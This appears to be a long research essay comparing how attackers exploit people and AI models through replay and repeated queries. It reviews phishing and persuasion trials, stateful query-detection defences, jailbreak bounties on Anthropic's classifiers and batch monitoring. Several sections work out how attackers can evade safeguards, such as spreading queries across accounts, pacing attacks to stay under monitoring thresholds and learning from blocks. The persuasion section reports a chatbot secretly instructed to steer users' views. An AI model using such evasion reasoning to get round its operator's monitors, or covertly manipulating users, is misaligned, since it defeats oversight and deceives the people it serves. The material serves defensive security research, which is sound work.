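The halving is an assumption, and the ceiling holds only if suspicion lasts. If the chance of success returns to 10% after a quiet month, an attacker who tries once a month has the same odds per attempt as one who can replay. The argument therefore requires evidence on how strongly people react to a failed attempt and how soon they relax.

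### Memory as a defence and as a weakness

People do learn from repeated attacks if the attacker doesn't change. In *Security under Uncertainty* (2017), people defending in a security game gradually learned that an attacker's strategy was fixed and exploited it. Attackers who adapted to the defender's behaviour were harder to beat. The frozen KataGo, by contrast, kept losing to the same ring trap.

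Memory can also help an attacker, because a person who learns from experience can learn the wrong thing. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices in this way. Their method had three steps:

1. Record how people behave in a task, and train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
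2. Train a second program, the adversary, against this network. The adversary controls what the simulated person sees or earns, and reinforcement learning improves it until the simulated person behaves as the researchers want.
3. Use the adversary on new people.

Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to train the adversary directly on people, because people respond slowly and the training needs a great many samples. For one task, they used 324,000 simulated games just to choose the best version of the adversary. They tested 18 combinations of settings at nine stages of training, with 2,000 games for each test. The network that simulated people in these games had been trained on data from only 484 real people.

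| Task | People used to train the model | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's square 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the shapes came in random order |
| Trust game, adversary seeks profit | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |
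| Trust game, adversary seeks equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with a partner that repaid at random |

In the task with two squares, each choice earned either a reward or nothing. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not give one square more rewards than the other. It rewarded the square it wanted the person to choose until the person had settled on it, then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of those rewards went unseen.

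In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply later, and paid nothing in the last round.

Both tactics depend on the person's memory. Someone who forgot each round as it ended would have no habit or trust to exploit. Premise 1 is therefore true, but it does not by itself favour the person.

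In these experiments, the adversary could rehearse against the model of people without limit, then met each real person once. Most of the effect carried over to real people. In the task with two squares, the adversary steered simulated people to its square 76.4% of the time and real people 70% of the time. The model used for rehearsal had to resemble people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead steered the model of people to its square only 58.1% of the time.

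The tasks were also much simpler than real deception. The adversary controlled every reward, each reward was worth a cent, and people had only a few possible actions. Predicting which of two squares someone will click is much easier than predicting how an accountant will respond to a suspicious invoice.

The same method could help detect manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed such adversaries with networks of only four units and developed a way to audit reward schedules for covert steering.

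### Pictures altered to fool machines

Premise 4 implies that an attack prepared elsewhere should often fail on a new person. In the key-pressing task, however, people made more errors even though the adversary received no information about the person it faced. Experiments with altered pictures are stronger evidence against this implication, because the researchers prepared the alterations on image classifiers, without any model of human behaviour.

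In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) calculated small changes to pictures that made ten classifiers mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They had white-box access to the classifiers and added a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between the two animals.

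People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the changes had not simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same changes upside down, and these caused fewer mistakes. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For instance, people saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and could answer only "cat" or "dog". They chose the answer the picture had been altered towards more often than chance.

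The effect depended on the short viewing time. People who could look for as long as they liked generally still recognised the original object.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase in errors over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then ran three experiments without a time limit, each with nearly 400 people. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side and had to say, for example, which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. The alterations were at most half as large as before. People picked the version predicted by the classifiers more often than chance, by 4 to 6 percentage points on average.

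In the omelette-style experiment, people's responses to the smallest alterations matched the prediction on 52% of trials. The responses of a neural network that wasn't used to make the alterations matched it on 85.3%. Chance is 50% for both, so the network's margin above chance was about 18 times as large.

The researchers had not found the pictures by repeatedly querying the people or the network they tested, so replay on the target cannot explain this gap. Part of the difference between people and AI systems may be that a single input of this kind fools a network more easily. But the comparison also favours people, because the researchers had optimised the pictures on other networks and not on thousands of human answers.

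*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) challenged earlier experiments in which people seemed to agree with classifiers about strange pictures. When people chose from four plausible answers for each picture, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve, their agreement with the classifiers was weak and close to chance. The side-by-side experiments partly answer this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which animal or object the question named. But the effect is too small to be of much use against one person.

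### Probing a population

An attacker often doesn't need a particular person. A password from any of a hospital's 20,000 employees may be enough to get into its network. The formula for repeated tries applies here too, so one attempt on each of N employees is as likely to succeed at least once as N replays of a model with the same chance of success per try. No employee has to forget anything, because each attempt reaches someone new. This is the most serious objection to the argument from replay, and it leaves premises 1 and 2 true but irrelevant to many attacks.

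The attacker can also learn from a population. Advertisers routinely run *A/B tests*, in which they send two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and keep the one that gets the better response. A fraudster can do the same.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an experiment that shows what such tests could reveal. Over eight monthly campaigns in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly divided into groups that received ten different messages in different orders. The share of recipients who clicked the link was 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password, 18.6% for one about a traffic ticket, 27.7% for one about the dress code and 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

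If an attacker sent each of the ten messages to 100 people, the vacation notice would get more clicks than the traffic notice about 98% of the time. The attacker would need about 1,700 recipients for each message to distinguish the vacation notice from the dress-code notice with the same confidence, but would lose little by choosing the wrong one. After these 1,000 test emails, the attacker would probably have a message that gets more than twice as many clicks as one picked at random. The vacation notice would have a 97% chance of fooling at least one person if sent to ten.

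An A/B test shows each version of a message to different people, because seeing one version would affect how a person reacts to the other. Differences between people add noise to the comparison, as does randomness in a language model's replies. But a test on people needs a new person for each first reaction, whereas one model can supply all the replies.

#### The same employees over eight months

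The hospital also tested the same people repeatedly. The share of employees who had clicked on at least one phishing link rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Ho and colleagues conclude that, with enough time and effort, attackers could probably fool a large fraction of an organisation's staff.

The click rates give a rough check on how much the earlier emails protected people. Employees received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them on average. If everyone had been equally easy to fool and earlier emails had made no difference, about 64% would have clicked at least once, not much more than the measured 56%. By the same calculation, about 1% would have clicked on four or more links, but 3.5% did. Some employees were therefore easier to fool than others, and learning from earlier emails may also explain part of the gap between 64% and 56%. Still, the clicks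 were spread far more evenly than the successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in computer use, which all occurred in a single scenario.

Most employees who clicked learned of their mistake at once, because four-fifths of the staff were in groups that saw a training page after a click. The rest saw only an error message. The trained groups later failed just 1.7 percentage points less often on average, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues point out that more careful employees may also be more likely to finish their training.

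These results count against premise 2, at least for emails. Falling for one email and being told so hardly protected people against a different email a month later. The hospital did not test the case closest to replay, in which someone receives twenty variations on one message in an afternoon. Such a person would surely notice. One group received the same DocuSign message twice, six months apart, but Ho and colleagues did not design the study to measure the effect of repetition.

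A real phishing campaign would be harder than the simulated one. The hospital had configured its email system to let the simulated messages through, whereas a real attacker has to get past the filters. A click also does not always give the attacker a password. And if one employee reports a real phishing email, the security team may delete it from every inbox, so the attempts on different employees are not independent. The study recorded clicks rather than reports, and a report would not have stopped a campaign that the hospital itself was running, so premise 3 remains untested.

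Probing a population helps less if the attacker needs one specific person, such as the only manager who can approve a large payment. The attacker can find out what works on managers in general, but gets few chances with this one.

### The persuasion trials of 2026

An email takes little effort to send, but a conversation takes up time on both sides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

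The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than randomly chosen laypeople. In a separate test with real money, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues' project shows what practice on people can achieve. They searched for good persuaders across a population of listeners by holding a tournament in which 1,154 laypeople had 9,475 conversations and the most persuasive advanced. The winners later moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for laypeople chosen at random. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, 9,475 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £27,000 in payments to the listeners alone, compared with $80 for Hayase and colleagues'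 whole attack on a language model.

The researchers also coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and could ask what the AI would have said at any point in a transcript. Their results improved by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance. The coaching tool could suggest a different argument for any moment in the conversation, but unlike a search with replay, it could not show how the listener would have answered.

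The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did only as well as the coached debaters. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by sending more information in one conversation, without a second try.

#### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

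A chatbot that people use every day gets many chances to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) designed a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the views of a randomly chosen group of users on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

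| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote could be due to chance. The shift on the full attitude scale was barely statistically significant.

One reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added features to steer users towards economic topics. But more exposure did not seem to strengthen the effect. Velez and colleagues divided users by how many chances to raise basic income their earlier conversations would have offered. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet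 the top third did not change their views more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect over time.

#### What the trials say about suspicion

Users noticed the covert persuasion slightly. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Leaving a service is a mild form of retaliation that matters to a company that wants to keep its customers. However, users' trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change during the eight weeks.

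People can also notice an attempt at persuasion and still be swayed by it. Those who had the open conversation recognised the persuasion far more clearly than those exposed to covert persuasion, and they changed their minds about ten times as much. People might react differently to a swindler asking for a bank transfer, since changing an opinion on policy costs them no money.

Other studies found mixed evidence that suspicion protects people. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much listeners felt they had been lied to. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince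 a machine. A review, *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), found the evidence on vigilance inconclusive, but found that domain knowledge and some kinds of experience made people harder to deceive.

#### Why neither trial tests replay

Neither trial returned a person to an earlier state to try a different argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI talked with each person once per issue in each study, and did not revise its approach after seeing the person's final rating. Velez and colleagues' chatbot returned to the same subject over eight weeks, but users had already read its earlier arguments, and it did not use a search to adjust those arguments based on what had moved people before.

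The two trials also measured the average change of opinion, while ASR@N measures whether an attack succeeds at least once in N attempts. An average can stay nearly the same even when a few people change their minds completely.

Velez and colleagues did use replay on the chatbot. They fed it recorded conversations from before the experiment to see how often it would bring up basic income under different instructions. In another test, they gave it the users' opening messages again with the instruction for open persuasion, then scored the replies using a program trained to predict people's preferences. The program scored the covert replies higher than the open ones. An attacker could test replies on such a program without approaching anyone, though a reply people like may not persuade them.

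Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants in their trial again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed a policy rated their agreement once more, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Opinions had largely returned to where they started, but an attacker still could not treat these people as reset, because someone can go back to an old opinion and still remember the conversation.

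Outside experiments, an attacker also has to get people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning by considering both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies are not visible in the real world. The results from Velez and colleagues suggest why. The evidence therefore supports Premise 5 well for conversations, where attention is scarce, but poorly for emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

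### Comparing people and models under equal numbers of tries

Nobody can return a person to an earlier state, and this clearly limits attackers in one respect. Dezfouli and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of simulated games, which they could not have played with people. Their results also show that a model of people can partly make up for the lack of replay, at least in simple tasks. The hospital study shows that an attacker who has access to a large population and is willing to wait can do without replay.

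The central claim, that a failed attempt protects a person against the next one, still rests mostly on argument. None of these experiments measured how much one failure lowers the chance that a similar attempt soon afterwards will succeed, and none gave people and language models the same number of tries at the same task. There is even less evidence on how often people report an attempt and how much a report hinders the attacker.

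An experiment could do this with a simulated office inbox. The target, a person or a language model, handles routine requests under a rule such as never sending the customer list outside the company. The same attacking program writes 20 messages, revising each one in the light of the replies. The experiment would need four groups:

| Target | Same target for all 20 tries | New start for every try |
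|---|---|---|
| Person | One person receives all 20 messages | Twenty people receive one message each |
| Language model | The model keeps all earlier messages in view | The model starts afresh each time |

The difference between the two columns for the language model would measure the value of replay. For people, it would measure how much memory and suspicion protect them, and the right-hand column would show how well an attacker can do by probing a population. If a model that kept all earlier messages in view resisted as well as a person did, the attacker's advantage would come from replay. If it still failed much more often than a person, the model would be easier to deceive.

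The researchers would have to choose tasks on which people and models fail about equally often on the first try. Otherwise, a difference after 20 tries might only reflect a difference at the start. They should also give every target a way to report a message, and run some trials in which a report ends the attack. To test the effect of rehearsal, they could send the best message from each search to a hundred new targets, once each.

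With 200 separate searches in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of about ten percentage points in ASR@20. The group with a new person for every try would need up to 4,000 people, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. Participants would have to consent to a study in which someone may try to deceive them, which would put them on their guard from the first message. The hospital's employees also knew that simulated phishing took place, but not when, and over half still clicked.

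## Trials of defences that limit, log or punish repeated queries

The operator of a hosted model can reduce the advantage of replay by storing and comparing queries, returning less information, charging more, banning accounts and changing the model. Researchers have tested some of these defences much more thoroughly than others.

### Remembering earlier queries

Search algorithms for image classifiers send many nearly identical pictures, which most customers have no reason to do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on this difference:

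1. Store each user's recent queries for a limited time.
2. Convert every picture into 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar-looking pictures similar numbers.
3. For each new picture, find the 50 most similar ones in the user's history and average their distances from it.
4. Flag the query if the average is below a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.
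5. Ban the account and clear its history.

They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but the attacker would have lost an account with each detection. The researchers also designed attacks that disguise the similarity between queries. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and still needed 97 accounts.

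A ban also gives the attacker information, because it shows which query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that an attacker could learn roughly 5.6 bits per account from this. If the operator carried out bans only when an account's query count reached a power of two, the figure would fall to at most 4.4 bits, but an attacker could send up to twice as many queries from each account.

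Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that a persistent attacker would simply open more accounts. Their defence therefore compares each picture with those from all users, in three steps:

1. Round the pixel values so coarsely that tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay the picture out as one long row of numbers and compute a code for every run of 20 or 50 neighbouring values. The calculation includes a secret random number, so that attackers cannot predict the codes. Keep the top 50 codes in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint.
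3. Flag the picture if more than 25 of its codes match those of a single stored fingerprint.

Blacklight rejects flagged queries instead of banning the sender, so a false alarm denies an honest customer only one answer. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. The table compares it with the 2019 method on CIFAR-10, against attackers who continued after each detection.

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 method | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, 2019 method | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
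|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison puts the 2019 method at a disadvantage. The method clears its history after every detection and then needs 50 new queries before it can flag another, so it can never flag more than about 2% of queries. Its protection comes from making attackers pay for new accounts, a cost this test left out.

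Blacklight also has to delete old fingerprints periodically. If it did so daily, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next deletion would have needed about three years to complete the fastest attack.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that attacks adapted to stateful defences could still defeat four of them, including Blacklight and the 2019 method. A newer detector, from *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), did better against one of these attacks, which succeeded only by adding so much noise that the picture was no longer useful. The paper argues that any other adapted attack would need a similar amount of noise, but the result from one attack is weak evidence for that.

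The operator of a stateful defence can catch more attacks by loosening its definition of "similar" queries, but this also causes more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on detection rates for a broad class of these defences, so tuning cannot raise detection above those limits.

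#### Why text is harder

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar queries will not stop iterative jailbreaking, and gives three reasons why this defence is harder to apply to language models. Attackers can reword a request freely, so the defence has to compare meanings. Honest users also send many similar requests, so it must decide whether a group of similar queries is harmful. It also has to cover all users' traffic, because attackers can use many accounts.

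Stateful defences, which remember past queries, may be more useful against people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, since no single question reveals the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) built a test for this case and found stateful defences promising, while many existing defences performed poorly.

### How many accounts an attack needs

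Suppose that an operator bans an account after 20 flagged queries, and that an attack needs 10,000 queries. If the monitor flags every query, each account lasts for 20 queries and the attacker needs 500 accounts. If the monitor flags only a share d of the queries, an account lasts for 20/d queries on average, and the attacker needs

10,000 · d / 20

accounts. This assumes that flagged queries still get useful answers. If the operator blocks them, and the attack needs 10,000 answered queries, the number rises to

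10,000 · d / [20 · (1 − d)].

| Share of queries flagged | Queries per account | Accounts if flagged queries get answers | Accounts if the operator blocks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 500 | No number is enough |
| 96% | 21 | 480 | 12,000 |
| 93.1% | 21 | 466 | 6,750 |
| 72.7% | 28 | 364 | 1,330 |
| 50% | 40 | 250 | 500 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 56 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

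The 96% is roughly Blacklight's result against HopSkipJump. The next two figures come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues' *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their monitor, which reads a language model's internal activations, detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used a second language model to read the text detected 72.7%. They set the false-alarm limit at 5% of harmless sessions.

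With the better of these two monitors, the attacker needs only about 100 more accounts if flagged queries still get answers, and about five times that number if the operator blocks them. Blocking helps less when the attacker is looking for a wording that the monitor misses, because the attacker learns something from every block. The number of extra accounts needed is then closer to 100.

The ban threshold matters as much as the monitor. If the monitor flags 2% of the attacker's queries, the attacker needs 10 accounts when the operator bans after 20 flags and 200 when the operator bans after one. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, honest customers would lose their accounts about once every 1,000 queries if the operator banned after one flag.

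Even a threshold of 20 is too low if the count never resets, because an honest customer with 5% of queries wrongly flagged would reach it after about 400 queries. Resetting the count every 100 queries would reduce the chance of a wrongful ban to about one in ten million for each hundred queries. But an attacker with 10% of queries flagged could then send all 10,000 from one account with an 82% chance of avoiding a ban, instead of needing 50 accounts.

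These calculations treat flags as independent, but in practice certain people set off most of the false alarms. A chemistry teacher will trigger a chemical weapons filter far more often than a novelist.

### Prices, rate limits and identity checks

Banning accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. One forum user reported paying an unofficial reseller $4 for access to Claude. At that price, 500 accounts would cost $2,000 and 12,000 would cost $48,000. An operator can raise the price by asking for a phone number, a credit card or a passport. The experiments on stateful detection count accounts but do not measure what a verified one costs an attacker, so the benefit of identity checks is largely unknown. Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. An operator could limit this harm by requiring a passport only for the riskiest services,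 such as a model with advanced knowledge of biology.

Rate limits depend on identity checks too. A limit of 100 queries a day stretches a 10,000-query attack to 100 days on one account, but an attacker with 500 accounts can finish on the first day.

Ordinary prices and rate limits do little to hinder attackers. In 2019 Google's image service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allowed 1,800 a minute, so an attacker could send 10,000 queries in under six minutes for $15. Raising the price a hundredfold would deter some attackers, but honest customers would pay the same increase.

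A service that charges its ordinary prices and also stores past queries can make attacks much slower or more expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who has one account and wants to avoid any detection. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, their best attack takes over a year, because the attacker has to wait 97 times for the history to expire. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to pay for unrelated queries to push out the old ones, which raises the bill from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing 100 hours of queries would have cost the service at most 14 cents a month per user.

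### Giving the attacker less feedback

Hiding a classifier's scores helps less once attackers can switch to an algorithm that does not need them. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the fastest attack that used scores took a median of 3,066 queries, and HopSkipJump, which does not use them, took 12,625. With the scores hidden, the best available attack therefore needed about four times as many queries. The comparison is rough because the two attacks had different limits on how much they could change a picture.

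An operator can also add noise to the answers. If the noise in a score has a typical size of s, averaging the scores from m repeated queries reduces it to about s/√m. If the operator makes the noise ten times as large, the attacker therefore needs a hundred times as many queries to average it down to the same level.

Adding noise to the labels harms honest users more than attackers. Suppose a service gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, at random. An attacker who asks five times and takes the majority answer is wrong 0.9% of the time, while a customer who asks once is wrong 10% of the time. The operator can prevent this by giving the same answer whenever a query is repeated, or by detecting the repetition.

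Li and colleagues considered sending misleading answers only to suspected attackers but decided against it. The service would need extra computation to produce believable errors, and would have to be careful never to give an attacker a correct answer by mistake.

A chatbot's answers give an attacker feedback, but the operator cannot withhold much of them because honest users need them too. The operator can still give the same short refusal to every blocked request, without revealing which safeguard blocked it.

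### The bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their developers write a list of allowed and forbidden topics, have a language model generate examples of both, and train the classifiers on those examples. The classifiers do not use a user's earlier conversations, so they are not a stateful defence. But an operator can count their flags, and Anthropic has paid people to attack the classifiers repeatedly.

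Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a first bounty for an early prototype, which offered participants up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a later public demonstration, in February 2025, that used eight questions about chemical weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

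| | First bounty | Public demonstration | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 | Not given |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| People who got answers to every question | None | 4 | None |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1 | None |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | Not given | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |

The prototype's success is less impressive than it looks from the hours, because it also refused almost half of ordinary users' requests, too many for a commercial service. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, those figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With the original list of topics, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary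 traffic.

Four people passed all eight levels of the public demonstration, all in the last two of its seven days. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a real attack would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. On a real service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and trained the classifiers against successful methods.

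#### The successor

The successor judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, whereas the older system used separate classifiers for questions and answers. A check of the model's internal activations, which requires very little computation, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

In about 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious weakness. This method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare this result with those for three earlier designs. Computing requirements are relative to the old design.

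| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Successor | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The gain in security is less certain because the evidence for it is that only one weakness was found. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The lack of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence. If people needed 3,700 hours on average to find one, as in the public demonstration, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

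The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. The refusal rate was 87% lower than the 0.38% published in 2025, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' later rebuild of the old design.

Nobody in the bounty for the third design in the table found a universal jailbreak, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that an automated attack had beaten classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI but had raised many flags. The paper therefore recommended monitoring queries in batches.

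### Monitoring queries in batches

According to UK AISI, batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a service's traffic instead of judging one interaction at a time. It can catch an attacker who spreads queries over so many accounts that none reaches the ban threshold.

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and wrongly flags 0.05% of them, or 500. By chance alone, this number typically varies by about 22 from day to day. An attacker sends 10,000 queries, 20 from each of 500 accounts, and the monitor flags half of them. Each account has only about ten flags, so few if any reach 20, but the daily total rises from about 500 to about 5,500.

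An attacker who spreads the attack over a longer period is harder to notice. To keep the increase in flags within twice the usual daily variation, the attacker could add about 45 flags a day and would need nearly four months. On a service with 100 million queries a day, the usual variation is about 224 flags, and the same attack would take less than two weeks. A large service therefore cannot rely on the total number of flags alone and must also work out which flagged queries belong to the same attack, a difficulty it shares with other stateful defences for text.

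### Patching and retraining

When an operator changes the model or its filters, the attacker no longer has a fixed target to test against. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well a developer could adapt defences after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. The most successful method generated many similar jailbreaks from these examples and trained a filter on them. It substantially reduced the jailbreaks' success rate, even for variants unlike the examples, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests.

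A patch is more useful the sooner it arrives. Suppose every new jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, as the serious weakness in Anthropic's successor system did, and the developer blocks it three hours after its first use. An attacker then gets one hour of access for every ten hours of searching. If the patch takes 30 days, the same 30-hour search gives 720 hours of access. Even a fast patch comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

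Patching also depends on logs, because the developer has to notice the attack first. The KataGo experiments showed that retraining against known attacks does not stop attackers from finding new ones by searching again.

### Attackers who leave little to detect

Some attacks need so few queries that counting queries does not stop them. When Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 13 to 46 queries. Even if the operator flagged every query and banned each account after 20, an attacker would need only one to three accounts. The same ban becomes more effective as newer models become harder to attack, because ten times as many queries require ten times as many accounts. The 2019 detector cannot flag anything before an account's 51st query. Its designers also point out that their classifier misclassifies 8% of ordinary pictures, so an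 attacker who wants any wrong answer needs about 13 tries.

Rehearsal on an open-weight model has the same effect. Even a wording that works on the real target only one time in five will probably succeed within ten tries, which is too few to trigger a ban that requires 20 flags.

The operator can make the target more resistant to attacks developed elsewhere. Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined their detector with a classifier trained on altered pictures. This reduced the success rate of one transferred attack from 74% to 14%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

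### The cost to honest users

Longer records catch slower attackers, but they also hold more private information. An attacker who has to wait 97 times for the history to expire needs about three months if the service keeps it for a day and eight years if it keeps it for a month. For pictures, the service can reduce the privacy risk by storing only a summary. The 2019 method keeps 256 numbers per picture, and Blacklight keeps codes that are hard to turn back into the picture. With a language model, anyone investigating a flag usually has to read the conversation, which may be about an illness or a legal dispute.

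Legitimate users also send similar queries. A student whose question about poisons is refused will probably rephrase it, and a company may send the same instructions thousands of times, changing only the customer's name. The published false-alarm rates for image defences come from collections of unrelated photographs, so they are a poor guide to how often such users would be flagged. Blacklight could easily flag a customer who sends successive frames from a fixed camera. That customer would lose most of the answers if the service only rejects flagged queries, and all access if it bans accounts.
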